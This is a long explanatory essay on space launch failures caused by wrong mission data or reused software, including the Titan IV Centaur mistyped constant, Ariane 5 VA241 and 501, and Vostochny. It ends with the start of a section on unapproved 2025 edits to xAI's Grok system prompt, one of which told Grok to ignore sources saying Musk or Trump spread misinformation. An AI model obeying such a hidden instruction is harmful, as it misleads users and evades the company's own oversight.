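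The last 66 Shuttle launches all used DOLILU successfully, which is evidence for the process but doesn't prove that it was very safe. If DOLILU had carried a 4.4 percent chance of causing a failure on each launch, 66 successes in a row would still have occurred about one time in 20.

### Whether software or procedure should set the limits

Picka and Glenn advise future programs to let engineers uplink every reconfigurable value and to use procedures to control which ones they may change. Their main reason is cost. The Shuttle program had to modify its flight software and ground systems repeatedly because the original list of values that could be uplinked was too short.

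A procedure can be changed quickly, but it works only if people follow it. A tired or mistaken controller cannot change a value if the flight software does not accept new ones. Making a value changeable can also introduce an error, as it did with the 1.61 acceleration limit in 1982.

Restrictions can also be built into ground software. Santiago (2005), in *Data Processing System Console Handbook*, describes a command that flight controllers used to diagnose faults in the orbiter's electronics. The designers deliberately left validity checks out of the flight software to keep it simple, and put them in the controllers' workstations. The command was one of a general type that could cause a loss of vehicle control if its bit pattern was wrong. The workstation therefore fixed the code that identified the command, and operators could not enter a different one. A flight director also had to approve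 using this command type, and a separate controller enabled it only for that code.

Ground checks of this kind would answer much of the objection to Picka and Glenn's advice. The vehicle could accept any new value, while the ground software blocked values not on the list approved for the mission. Engineers could revise that list without changing the flight program. But the ground software would also need testing, and it would protect the vehicle only if every uplink had to pass through it. For a few values that could destroy the vehicle, a further check on board would be worth the extra code.

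## The 1999 Titan IV Centaur failure

Like the Shuttle program, the Titan IV program loaded new data for each mission into established flight software. On its third Milstar mission, one constant was a tenth of its correct value. The error cost the Air Force a communications satellite worth about $800 million and a launcher worth $433 million. Nobody had identified the constant as critical before the launch.

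Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* reconstructs the loss from the Air Force accident investigation board's report. The board found that an engineer entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 for a constant called I1(25). Aviation Week's *Murphy's Law* attributed the accident to a decimal point, which is nearly right. The engineer typed the digits correctly but mistyped or omitted the exponent.

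The constant was in the software of the Centaur, the upper stage that was supposed to carry the satellite to geosynchronous orbit, about 22,300 miles (35,900 km) up. The Centaur's navigation unit ran two programs. Honeywell's software measured the stage's motion, and Lockheed Martin's flight control software used those measurements to command the main engines and small hydrazine thrusters. The constant was for a filter in Honeywell's program, but Lockheed Martin designed the filter's constants. Because of this division, most of the people checking the flight software concentrated on Lockheed Martin's program and knew little about Honeywell's.

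### From the memo to the flight tape

The filter smoothed the measured roll rate, which is how fast the stage turns about its long axis. It was meant to keep the Centaur from reacting to fuel in the satellite, which could slosh at about two cycles every three seconds. The satellite's manufacturer asked for the filter early in the design of the first Milstar. It later decided the filter was unnecessary and told Lockheed Martin, which kept the filter for the first and later flights for consistency.

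That decision probably avoided changing and retesting flight code, but it also meant that engineers had to supply five correct constants for a filter that did nothing for the mission.

Lockheed Martin's control dynamics group designed the constants and sent them to the flight software group in a memo on December 23, 1997. The memo listed the correct values on paper and gave the location of an electronic copy, but did not specify which the software engineers should use.

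More than a year later, in early 1999, a flight software engineer assembled the data for the tape that would load the Centaur's computer. The more than 700 constants came from several groups, at different times and in different formats. The engineer could merge some from files but had to type others from paper. The file named in the memo was no longer there when the engineer looked for it, so the engineer started from a different file, in which only the five roll filter constants needed changing, and typed them by hand.

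Engineers often write such numbers with an exponent. In one common notation, −1.992476 becomes −0.1992476E+01, where E+01 means "times ten". If the exponent is E+00 or is missing, the same digits mean −0.1992476.

The engineer's supervisor did not check the typed values. Only one other person did, a control dynamics engineer responsible for designing the constants, who compared a printout from the tape with the list in the memo. The two documents formatted decimals and exponents differently, so even a correct entry could look different. He missed the error and signed for the constants, and his own supervisor did not review the sign-off.

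He also did not know that a colleague had typed the values by hand, or that nobody would run them in a simulation before launch. Leveson suggests that he may have taken less care as a result, which is plausible because an engineer who expects a list to be an electronic copy of his own file has little reason to check every exponent.

Lockheed Martin's quality assurance staff then confirmed that the sign-off report had all the proper signatures. They had also rated the risk of each area, but only by how often it had caused trouble on past launches. The constants had never caused any, so the staff rated them low risk.

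### Why the roll rate vanished

The accounts of the accident do not give the filter's equation. The following example is therefore an illustration, based on a common type of digital filter that also needs five constants. It calculates each new output from the last three readings and its own last two outputs:

y_n = c_0 x_n + c_1 x_{n−1} + c_2 x_{n−2} − a y_{n−1} − b y_{n−2}

Here x is the measured roll rate and y is the filtered one. Suppose that the stage rolls at a steady rate. Once the filter has settled, all the readings equal x and all the outputs equal y, so

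y = x × (c_0 + c_1 + c_2) / (1 + a + b)

The fraction is the filter's *steady gain*. A filter that should remove only rapid wobbling needs a steady gain of 1, so that a constant roll passes through unchanged. Let a be the real constant, −1.992476, and assume that b is 0.992490. The bottom of the fraction is then

1 − 1.992476 + 0.992490 = 0.000014

and the designers would choose c_0, c_1 and c_2 so that they also add up to 0.000014. Now replace a with −0.1992476 and leave the other four constants alone. The bottom becomes

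1 − 0.1992476 + 0.992490 = 1.7932424

and the steady gain falls from 1 to about 0.0000078, or roughly 1/128,000. If the stage rolled at 10 degrees per second, the flight control software would receive a rate of less than a ten-thousandth of a degree per second. This agrees with the board's finding that the incorrect constant zeroed the roll rate data.

In the invented steering program, a mass ten times too small made the burn ten times too short. A tenfold error has a far larger effect here because the correct constants almost cancel one another. Even changing the last digit of the correct value, from −1.992476 to −1.992475, would lower the steady gain by about 7 percent.

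Engineers commonly check whether a filter is stable, meaning that its output dies away after a disturbance instead of growing. A filter of this type is stable if b is between −1 and 1 and the size of a is less than 1 + b, which is 1.992490 in the example. The correct constant is within this limit by only 0.000014 and the mistyped one is well within it, so a range check that used the same limits would accept both.

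Checking the filter's steady gain would catch the mistyped constant and takes only a few additions and a division. But someone has to know what the filter is for and write down what its gain should be.

### Tests that used other values

Lockheed Martin and its contractors tested the Centaur's software extensively, but no test or simulation before the Centaur reached the launch site ran the navigation unit's software with the constants on the flight tape.

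| Check | Roll filter values used | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell's tests of its own software | Not those on the flight tape | Errors in the program |
| Lockheed Martin's system simulation | A separate file built from the correct design values | Errors in how the two programs worked together |
| Design review by Analex in Cleveland | The correct values, from a design report | Errors in the design |
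| Simulation by Analex in Denver | Default values | Errors in how programmers had implemented the design |
| Data comparison by Analex in Denver | The wrong value on both sides | Errors in converting the data to another format |

Lockheed Martin's simulation laboratory ran the real flight control software with simulated filters. Its builders had made it able to run the actual flight constants, but after a series of corporate mergers its engineers did not know this. They later determined that a simulation with those constants would have caught the error.

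Analex was the contractor for independent verification. Its Cleveland office confirmed that the autopilot's design was sound, and the report it examined contained the correct constant, −1.992476. Its Denver office used default constants to check that the software implemented the design. The Denver engineers thought their simulation could not adequately test the real constants because it treated the vehicle as a rigid body and would not exercise the filters enough. After the accident, they too found that using the real constants would have exposed the error.

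Their reasoning would probably have been sound if the mistake had been subtler, because a simulation without sloshing fuel cannot show how well a filter suppresses the effects of sloshing. But this error was large enough to find even in such a simulation, since the reported roll rate would be almost zero while the vehicle rolled.

The Denver office also checked that the constants were within an allowed range and compared them bit by bit with the firing tables, but those tables already contained the wrong number, so the comparison confirmed only that the format conversion had preserved it. Lockheed Martin had supplied Analex with a reference set of constants called the "truth baseline". This set came from the signed-off values, so the independent comparison relied on the same signature that had let the error through. The Denver engineers did not know that someone had typed the filter constants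 by hand.

Each office did its job correctly. Cleveland verified the designers' numbers, and Denver verified the program with different numbers. This resembles IBM's argument that a program tested with several sets of coefficients can be trusted with others. The argument held for the Centaur's program, whose filter algorithm operated as designed, but testing with other numbers could not show whether the tape held the numbers the designers had chosen. The Shuttle program checked its final data by flying simulated missions with it.

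### Warnings at the launch site

Engineers loaded the flight tape into the Centaur on April 14, 1999, and from then on the navigation unit used the wrong constant. A rocket on its pad turns with the Earth at 15 degrees per hour, and for a vertical rocket at Cape Canaveral's latitude, about 7 degrees per hour of this is roll. This roll was the steady input needed to test the filter, and the filtered roll rate was far too low. But no procedure required anyone to plot the rates and compare them with the Earth's rotation.

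The launch team completed its last combined systems test on April 19, according to Cleary's *Atlas and Titan Space Operations at Cape Canaveral 1993–2006*, a history by the Air Force wing there. A few days later, Lockheed Martin staff at the Cape noticed roll rates much lower than they expected. They asked the company's guidance specialists on site, who could not explain the readings either and told them to call the control dynamics engineers in Denver.

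On Friday, April 23, a guidance engineer left a voicemail for the head of that group. She said the roll rate had changed significantly after engineers entered the latest filter constants, and she asked for a call back to her or her supervisor. She also emailed her supervisor, who was on vacation until Monday.

The head of the group and the engineer who had originally specified the filter constants listened to the message together. They called the supervisor, who had just returned and could not find the email. He promised to call back, and the engineer left the room. After the supervisor found the email, he discussed it with only the head of the group, who explained that the filter values had changed on the tape loaded on April 14, so the roll rate should change too. Both men accepted this.

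The explanation was correct that the values had changed, but nobody had calculated how large the change in roll rate should be. The Denver engineers did not ask for a printout of the readings or speak to the guidance engineer who had raised the question. A printout might have led the designer of the constants to recognize the error, since he knew what the filter was supposed to do.

On launch day, April 30, an engineer with the Air Force's launch squadron noticed the low roll rates and ran a check on the gyroscopes. The program for this check used default filter constants instead of those on the tape, so it correctly showed that the gyroscopes were sensing the Earth's rotation. The launch crew apparently did not know that the check used different constants. Another squadron engineer saw the low readings when the service tower rolled back from the rocket, but he had no instructions for reviewing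 them and no reference value to compare them with.

That morning, the launch team extended a planned hold in the countdown to 1 hour and 34 minutes to finish work delayed by rain and lightning. The low roll rate led to no similar delay. The engineers considered it a "concern", not a "deviation", and were unsure how to report or track it, so they discussed it by voicemail, email and phone instead of using a formal process that could have required an answer before launch.

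Aviation Week's *Missing the Obvious* claims that people knew the root cause before the launch. Leveson's account supports the weaker claim that several people knew about a symptom, but nobody is known to have connected it with a mistyped constant. The launch crew did not understand the filter well enough to make that connection, and only the engineers who had designed its constants knew what a filtered roll rate of zero would do in flight.

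### The flight

A simplified controller shows why the missing roll rate mattered. Suppose that the engines turn the stage back toward its intended roll angle according to

roll acceleration = −kθ − cω

where θ is the error in the angle, ω is the roll rate reported by the filter, and k and c are positive constants. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the stage back, and the second acts like a brake. If the reported rate is always zero, the brake disappears. The stage then swings past the intended angle, returns and swings past it again, and any delay in the engines' response makes the swings grow. The Centaur's real controls were more complicated, but the stage did roll back and forth.

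The Titan lifted off at 12:30 p.m. local time, and the early part of the flight went well. The Centaur was then supposed to fire its main engines three times. The first burn would put it into a low parking orbit, the second into a long elliptical orbit, and the third into the final circular orbit.

During the first burn, the rolling made the propellant slosh in the Centaur's tanks, which pushed the stage unpredictably and disturbed the flow to the engines. By the end of the burn, about 11 and a half minutes after liftoff, the stage was also pitching and yawing. The flight control software miscalculated when to shut the engines down, and the Centaur was tumbling when it entered the wrong parking orbit.

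The thrusters eventually steadied the stage in pitch and yaw, but it kept oscillating in roll. The effort used almost 85 percent of their hydrazine.

The Centaur was pointing in the right direction when the second burn began, 1 hour and 6 minutes after liftoff, but it soon began rolling back and forth again in growing swings. By about two minutes into the burn, the excessive roll commands had overwhelmed the pitch and yaw controls as well, and the stage tumbled until the burn ended. The thrusters ran out of hydrazine about 12 minutes later.

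The third burn started earlier than planned, 2 hours and 34 minutes after liftoff, and was too short. With no hydrazine left, the Centaur could not stop tumbling. It released the satellite about two hours later in an orbit of 549 by 3,347 miles (about 880 by 5,390 km), far below the intended altitude.

Controllers tried to save the satellite by switching it on early, but they could not make contact for about three hours. They gained control 6 hours and 14 minutes after liftoff. By then the tumbling had damaged the satellite, and they could not have rescued the mission. They spent several days moving it to an orbit where it would not endanger other satellites, and shut it down on May 10.

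Neither program malfunctioned. Honeywell's software applied the filter with the constants it was given, and Lockheed Martin's software steered according to the roll rate it received. Leveson notes that the board did not explore whether the flight control software could have recognized an implausible roll rate. She adds that the Centaur might have been unable to recover even if the software had recognized it.

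### The typist and the process

The board attributed the loss to a "failed software development, testing, and quality assurance process" that did not detect and correct a human error. It did not blame the engineer who typed the number, and it could not identify any single person or group responsible for understanding and controlling the whole process.

Leveson praises the board for this and goes further. Her method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organization has to set limits on the work of the level below and get feedback on whether that level is respecting them. For each group involved in the accident, from the software engineers up to the Air Force's program office, she examines which limits it should have enforced, what it did instead and what it wrongly believed.

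Her analysis repeatedly finds people mistaken about each other's work. The software engineers who built the database did not know that Analex would test with default values, and Analex did not know how Lockheed Martin had produced the filter constants. The launch crew may have assumed that development testing had removed all the software errors. Nobody had tested the flight tape, and "everyone thought someone else was doing it."

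The organizations had also lost people who might have noticed the gap. Many of the engineers who had designed the Centaur's software process left during the mergers that formed Lockheed Martin, and much of the reasoning behind it was lost when they did. The Air Force was moving from supervising the contractor's tasks ("oversight") to monitoring its processes ("insight"), but it had no detailed plan for the change. Its program office had no full-time support for the Titan/Centaur software and had cut outside technical support for monitoring software by more than half since 1994. At the launch site, managers had greatly reduced the number of engineers and left the rest to decide what to monitor.

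These explanations lead to different remedies:

- If the cause was careless typing, the remedy is to correct the tape and have a second person check the entries. But a second person had already checked this one. Two people typing the values separately, with a computer comparing the results, would probably have caught the slip. They would not have caught an error in the memo itself.
- The board's explanation calls for tests with the values that will actually fly. The evidence for this remedy is unusually good, because Lockheed Martin's laboratory and Analex each concluded afterwards that such a test would have revealed the error.
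- Leveson's analysis also calls for a study of what would happen if each constant were wrong, a formal route for reporting anomalies, and clear responsibility for every check. Analysts who had asked what a wrong roll filter constant could do, instead of how often constants had caused trouble, would probably have marked it as critical. A formal report might have put the strange readings in front of the designer.

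Leaving out the filter would have prevented this failure, but the same process could have let through an error in another of the 700 constants.

One reason for caution about Leveson's wider explanation is that some of its causal links are hard to test. Staff cuts may well have contributed, but nobody can know whether the engineers who were cut would have checked the constants. Leveson acknowledges that parts of her reconstruction are uncertain because the board's report was vague about some organizations, and she says her suggestion that managers were complacent is speculation.

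STAMP also deliberately avoids naming a root cause. This makes investigators less likely to blame the typist and look no further, but it gives managers with limited money little help in choosing what to fix first. On the evidence from this accident, they should have started with a simulation using the flight tape. That would not have required anyone to guess which constant was dangerous, and the laboratory already had the equipment. Leveson's account of lost knowledge and divided responsibility explains why the engineers never ran it.

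### Changes after the loss

Lockheed Martin commissioned an independent review on May 4, the day officials declared the mission a failure (Lockheed Martin, 1999). The 16-member team also examined the company's other recent launch failures and failed tests of a missile defense system. It recommended a strict policy of "test as you fly -- fly as you test", with special attention to critical events that cannot be tested this way. It also recommended making independent verification complete and truly independent, and making procedures more resistant to human error.

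These recommendations address the main gaps in the Milstar case. A test with the flown values would have revealed the wrong constant. Truly independent verifiers would have compared the tape with the designers' own numbers instead of the signed-off copy. The team also wanted the company to hold its product integrity engineers more accountable for the hardware and software assigned to them. Some of these engineers had seen the low roll rates at the launch site but could not explain them.

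Cleary reports that the team traced the company's failures over the previous two years to excessive cost-cutting, the loss of experienced people and poor quality assurance. The team proposed a plan to retain and reward employees with critical skills until the last Titan IV had flown. Such a plan could have helped preserve knowledge like the fact that the laboratory could run flight constants, which had been forgotten.

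The government carried out a broader review because five American launches had failed within about a year and a half. Three were government missions on Titan IVs, including the Milstar flight, and two were commercial Delta III launches. The three Titan IV failures cost nearly $3 billion in total, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship* (1999). The other two Titan IV missions failed for different technical reasons than the Milstar flight. Electrical shorts led to the destruction of one Titan in August 1998, and the two stages of the other's upper stage failed to separate properly on April 9, 1999. The review's 19 recommendations therefore dealt mostly with engineering discipline, clear accountability, and more government support and oversight. The call for more oversight was a move away from the reduced supervision of the preceding years.

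The next three Milstar satellites, launched on Titan IVs with Centaur upper stages in 2001, 2002 and 2003, all reached their intended orbits. This is only weak evidence that the reforms worked, because the second Milstar also reached its orbit in 1995, before the reforms.

Officials suspended preparations for the 2001 Milstar launch because engineers had doubts about a navigation unit on an Atlas rocket, and the Titan carried a similar one. Preparations stayed on hold until the engineers had cleared the Atlas unit. Before the 1999 Titan launch, by contrast, the launch team saw strange readings from that rocket's own navigation unit and launched without investigating them properly.

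## Three other launches in which mission data and program did not fit

The wrong constant on the Titan's flight tape differed from the number in its designers' memo. In three other launches that went wrong, the vehicles carried the numbers their paperwork specified, as far as investigators could tell. In each case, a value or program that had worked well on earlier missions did not suit the new one.

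### Ariane 5 flight VA241, January 2018

A launcher's inertial units measure how it turns and accelerates. They can only track changes from a starting direction, so engineers have to align them before liftoff. For this alignment, the mission data on the European Ariane 5 rocket included an azimuth, a compass angle measured clockwise from north.

On January 25, 2018, an Ariane 5 lifted off from French Guiana on flight VA241 with two communications satellites, SES-14 and Al Yah 3. The mission required an alignment azimuth of 70 degrees. An inquiry led by the European Space Agency (ESA) found that both inertial units had received 90 degrees, the usual value for launches toward geostationary orbit, according to ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018).

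The official statements mention only "special requirements", but *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018), from the trade publication Seradata, explains them. The rocket had to release Al Yah 3 at a right angle to the direction of flight. With the usual alignment, that maneuver would have taken one of the rocket's gyroscopes past its null position, so engineers planned to shift the reference direction by 20 degrees.

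SpaceNews reported that the error directed the rocket to 90 degrees instead of 70. However, these angles describe the reference direction, not the path. The rocket was supposed to fly roughly due east, a heading of about 90 degrees. In simplified form,

heading = alignment azimuth + programmed turn

The planned heading was 70 + 20 = 90 degrees. With the wrong alignment, the same program produced 90 + 20 = 110 degrees, which is 20 degrees too far south.

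This heading also explains the orbit. An orbit's inclination i is its tilt relative to the equator. For a launch from latitude φ on heading A,

cos i = cos φ × sin A

The launch site is about 5.2 degrees north of the equator. A heading of 90 degrees gives an inclination of 5.2 degrees, which the upper stage could reduce to the planned 3. A heading of 110 degrees gives 20.6 degrees, which matches the inclination reported in Spaceflight Now's *Investigators say erroneous navigation input led Ariane 5 rocket off course* (2018). The match is partly luck, because the formula ignores the Earth's rotation and the rocket's later steering.

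The satellites used their own engines to reach geostationary orbit, but this took extra fuel and time. Early reports disagreed about how long SES-14 would be delayed, with SpaceNews giving four weeks and Spaceflight Now about four months. Reaching the orbit was harder partly because the highest point of the starting orbit was not above the equator. Spaceflight101's *Figuring out the Ariane 5 VA241 Anomaly*, an unofficial reconstruction, estimated that correcting this at once could require up to 1,100 meters per second of extra speed change. If the operators waited several months for the orbit to drift into a better position, the total extra would be about 165 meters per second.

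**Why the checks accepted 90 degrees**

Ninety degrees was an ordinary value, so a range check would have passed it. Both units held the same value, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Arianespace (2018), the company that operated the rocket, traced the fault to an incorrect value in the specifications, so checking the units against their paperwork would not have helped. This was mainly an applicability error, since 90 degrees was right for most missions but not this one.

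Engineers tested each mission on a functional simulator before launch, but ESA acknowledges that this test did not cover a few parameters "because of their nature". ESA does not explain the phrase, but one plausible reason is that a simulator has to generate the signals that the inertial units would produce in flight. If it generates them for the alignment that the flight program expects, the test never uses the azimuth that the launch team will enter.

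The French politician Lachaud claimed in a February 2018 parliamentary question, *Fiabilité du lanceur Ariane*, that engineers had verified the flight program once instead of the usual twice, and pointed to staff cuts at Arianespace. The research minister, Frédérique Vidal, replied that the procedures had been strictly identical to those for earlier launches. Arianespace and the rocket's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, also denied any change.

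ESA's summary of the inquiry does not mention a skipped check. Even if the minister was right, her answer is only partly reassuring. The mission was unusual, and procedures that had worked for ordinary missions were poorly suited to catching a value that would have been right for one of them.

**The flight past Kourou**

The southward shift took the rocket close to Kourou, the nearest town to the launch site. Lachaud said it flew over the town. Vidal said it did not, but conceded that it came closer than on previous launches. Spaceflight101 used photographs of the rocket passing the Moon to estimate a heading of about 112 degrees, and concluded that the path came no closer to Kourou than about 1.1 km.

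The French space agency CNES is responsible for safety at the site. CNES's *During a launch* states that CNES never approves a path over residential areas and destroys any dangerously deviating rocket before it can leave a prepared flight corridor. Spaceflight101 estimates that VA241 left its corridor but stayed just outside the zone protecting the town. Safety officers would have seen the deviation on radar within half a minute. They had only about 40 seconds to end the flight safely, and they let it continue.

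Vidal argued that the rocket had never endangered the population because it was working perfectly. That argument is weak because a flight corridor is meant to protect people if the rocket fails later, and an engine failure near Kourou could have been dangerous on that path. Letting the rocket continue may still have been the safer choice, since destroying it near the town would have scattered debris.

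Onboard data did not reveal the problem, because the rocket calculated its position from the wrong reference direction. Contact ended 9 minutes and 26 seconds into the flight. Tracking stations in Brazil, Ascension Island, Gabon and Kenya had pointed their antennas at the planned path, and none picked up the rocket. Controllers did not learn that the satellites had survived until the satellites' operators received signals from them.

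**The remedies**

The inquiry recommended additional consistency checks and better methods for preparing and verifying launch documents. ESA reports that the companies' action plan also covered end-to-end verification of mission-specific parameters, particularly the few that the simulator did not test. ESA's inspector general was to monitor the work, and Arianespace planned to apply the recommendations to the next Ariane 5 launch, in March 2018.

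The consistency checks address this fault most directly. A second person reading the same document may accept 90 because it looks familiar. A check that adds the alignment azimuth to the programmed turn would show a heading of 110 degrees instead of the planned 90, even if each number looked normal.

### The Vostochny launch, November 2017

Two months before VA241, on November 28, 2017, a Soyuz-2.1b rocket lifted off from Vostochny, Russia's new spaceport in the Far East. It carried a Fregat upper stage, the Meteor-M 2-1 weather satellite and 18 smaller satellites. The Soyuz worked normally and released the Fregat after about nine and a half minutes. A minute later, the Fregat fired its engine while pointing in the wrong direction, and all 19 satellites fell back into the atmosphere.

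Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, said on state television that human error was to blame. "The rocket was really programmed as if it was taking off from Baikonur," he said, according to Spaceflight Now's *Russian official blames Nov. 28 launch failure on botched software programming*. Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, was Russia's main launch site. If he was right, the program was sound but somebody had loaded data for another launch site, an applicability error like the one on VA241.

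The official commission had already published a different explanation. Glavkosmos' *ROSCOSMOS. SOYUZ-2.1b FAILURE INVESTIGATION COMMISSION OUTPUTS* (2017) describes an algorithm problem that had stayed hidden through decades of successful Soyuz-Fregat launches. The Fregat had flown 61 missions from three other spaceports, but never with this combination of launch settings and flight directions.

**A full turn that wasn't needed**

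RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz fails to deliver 19 satellites from Vostochny* gives a more detailed explanation. The Soyuz and the Fregat had separate guidance systems, each with its own gyroscope platform, and the platforms' reference directions differed by 10 degrees. After liftoff, the rocket rolled to face its direction of flight. Each platform then had to turn back to zero by the shortest route.

At the older sites, the roll was normally no more than 140 degrees in either direction. Even with the extra 10 degrees, the Fregat's platform started at no more than 150, so the shortest route was backward to 0. Vostochny required a roll of about 174 degrees:

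- The Soyuz platform started at 174 degrees. Turning back to 0 took 174 degrees, less than the 186 needed to go forward to 360.
- The Fregat platform started at 174 + 10 = 184 degrees. Going forward to 360 took only 176 degrees, less than the 184 needed to go back to 0.

On a circle, 0 and 360 degrees are the same direction. In a computer, they are different numbers. Suppose that a simplified program calculates the necessary correction as

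correction = target angle − measured angle

With a target of 0 and a reading of 360, the result is −360 degrees, a full turn, even though the stage already points the right way. A correct program would first remove any complete turns, so that 360 became 0. On the actual flight, the Fregat began an unnecessary turn after separation and was still in the wrong orientation when its engine fired.

On these figures, the fault would appear only when the roll exceeded 170 degrees, and the Vostochny launch exceeded that by 4 degrees. This makes it an out-of-range use. It resembles the guidance failure in the first STS-28 load, where legitimate new values caused old, faulty code to run.

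**Which explanation fits better**

The commission's account is more convincing. It concluded that the same rocket, upper stage and payload might have flown successfully from Vostochny in summer, or with different drop zones (the areas where spent stages fall). Different drop zones could have changed the direction of flight and therefore the roll. If the Fregat had contained Baikonur's coordinates, another season or drop zone probably would not have prevented the failure.

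The commission's findings call for some caution because its members included experts from Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, which had an interest in the result. The commission also reported in its published summary that it found no errors in the flight software, right after describing an incorrect algorithm. Both statements could be true if programmers had faithfully coded a flawed method, but the summary doesn't make this clear.

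Rogozin's version may have simplified something true. RussianSpaceWeb's first sources had also said that the Fregat lacked the correct settings for Vostochny. The site later reported, as the commission did, that the guidance method worked for launches from the older sites but failed at the new one. Spaceflight101's *Previously Undetected Software Bug Potential Cause for Soyuz/Fregat Failure* likewise traced the loss to a software bug that Vostochny's unusual parameters had exposed.

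The repair depends on whether the data or the program was wrong. If somebody loaded Baikonur's coordinates, the program could stay as it was, but engineers should load the right coordinates, find out where the wrong ones came from, and check the site data against the launch pad before every flight.

If the algorithm was at fault, those precautions would not be enough, because a Vostochny launch with correct coordinates could still fail in the same way if its roll crossed the threshold. Engineers would have to correct the algorithm and look for other missions, from any site, that could trigger the fault. They would also have to give less weight to the 61 earlier missions, because those flights provided little evidence about rolls above 170 degrees.

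The diagnosis also affects who has to answer for the failure. If the cause is an untested condition rather than a wrong coordinate, attention shifts from the person who entered the data to the people who decided how much testing was enough. The commission ordered corrections to the algorithm and the regulations, and new procedures for simulating flights. A separate commission would consider whether officials were liable for decisions that left the mission's verification incomplete.

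### Ariane 5 flight 501, June 1996

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4. The rocket followed its intended path until that software failed, so nobody had loaded a wrong target or constant.

Like VA241, flight 501 carried two inertial units, one active and one as a backup. They had identical hardware and software. Part of the software aligned the units before liftoff and also calculated a number, the *horizontal bias*, to indicate how precise the alignment was. The failure went as follows:

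1. The alignment function kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff, although its results no longer served any purpose.
2. As the rocket gained horizontal speed, the horizontal bias grew. The program stored it as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can hold extremely large values.
3. The program then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.
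4. Horizontal speed built up about five times faster than on Ariane 4, and the horizontal bias exceeded the upper limit. The conversion failed with an *operand error*.
5. The program contained no instructions for dealing with an error in this conversion. Under the specification, the unit reported a failure, saved a record of it and shut down its processor.
6. The backup unit had already shut down for the same reason, one 72-millisecond data cycle earlier.
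7. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main flight computer processed as if they were measurements of the rocket's motion. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore its boosters away, which triggered its self-destruct system.

Step 4 could go unnoticed on Ariane 4. If the horizontal bias reached 8,000 (an invented figure) on a typical flight, it would use less than a quarter of the available range, and engineers might reasonably consider the margin generous. On a rocket that gained horizontal speed five times faster, the bias would reach 40,000 at the same point in the flight, and the conversion would fail.

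**Old assumptions in a new rocket**

The programmers had identified seven variables whose conversion could cause an operand error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent of its capacity, and believed that these variables had either physical limits or a large safety margin. That belief was wrong for the horizontal bias on Ariane 5. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to test it.

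The 40 seconds of unnecessary alignment also came from Ariane 4. On that rocket, it let the launch team restart a countdown stopped at the last moment without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this. Engineers kept it so that the two rockets could share software, probably because they were reluctant to change something that worked.

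The project's partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the inertial units' requirements and specification. They regarded the units as proven equipment, which probably made including the new trajectory seem unnecessary. But Ariane 4 flights had proved the units only at Ariane 4's speeds.

The supplier tested the units against their specification, which omitted the new trajectory, so no test exposed them to it. The supplier could have run such a test on the ground by feeding in simulated acceleration signals and turning the unit on a rotating table.

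Engineers simulated complete Ariane 5 flights with many real components, but they replaced the inertial units with software models that produced the units' expected outputs. They did this partly because they considered the real units fully qualified, and partly because it was difficult to generate artificial signals precise enough for them. The models always supplied plausible measurements, so the simulations could not reproduce a shutdown caused by the real units' code. After the accident, investigators ran the real inertial software with the trajectory from the actual flight, and it failed in the same way.

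**Software fault or system fault?**

The University of Bielefeld's *The Ariane 5 Failure* describes the immediate software fault, in which a value was too large to convert and no code handled the error. In another contribution published by the university, the computer scientist Gérard Le Lann argues that a fault in system engineering was the only cause of the failure. In his view, the overflow resulted from earlier decisions about the system, including leaving a useless alignment task running.

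Le Lann is right that correct programming depends on correct assumptions, since programmers cannot choose a safe number format without knowing how large the values will become. But his search for a single cause is less useful for preventing failures. Limiting the horizontal bias to 32,767 in the code would also have saved the rocket, even with the useless task still running, because nothing in flight depended on the result.

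In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the board advised engineers to switch off the alignment function immediately after liftoff and not to let any sensor stop sending its best available data. Either change would probably have prevented this accident. The board also called for complete simulations before every mission, with realistic inputs and as much real equipment as possible, which could reveal other faults that nobody had imagined.

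### The check that would have caught each fault

| Launch | Check most likely to have caught the fault | Check that would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| VA241 | Adding the alignment azimuth to the programmed turn and comparing the result with the planned heading | Comparing the inertial units with each other or with their specification |
| Vostochny, on the commission's account | Running the Fregat's real guidance algorithm through this mission's roll | Confirming the launch site's coordinates |
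| Flight 501 | Running the real inertial software on the planned Ariane 5 trajectory | Repeating the tests with Ariane 4 trajectories |

The VA241 check takes by far the least work, since it needs only an addition and the planned heading. It works because engineers already knew how the three angles should relate. Finding the other two faults required running the real software, because nobody knew which value would cause trouble. Tests with inputs well beyond the expected range might also have found them without using either mission's exact numbers.

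A full simulated flight would have been the best single check for all three launches, but only if it included the right parts. Engineers had simulated Ariane 5 flights before 501 and tested the mission on a simulator before VA241. The Russian commission reports that ground tests of the Vostochny trajectory, done by established methods, found no problem either. The simulations before 501 left out the real inertial units, and the one before VA241 left out the alignment value that the launch team would use. Engineers had excluded these items because they trusted them or found them hard to simulate, so a list of what each simulation left out would have been a good place to look for the next failure.

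## Changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. When an X user puts "@grok" in a post, an automated account replies in public. xAI blamed changes to Grok's system prompt for three episodes of bad output in 2025. It said that an employee made the first change without asking anyone, that somebody bypassed a review to make the second, and that the third happened when a software update accidentally added old instructions.

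### Two edits that nobody approved

In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, acknowledged the edit and said an employee had made it without asking for confirmation. According to The Decoder (2025), he added that the change did not match the company's values and that xAI reversed it once users complained.

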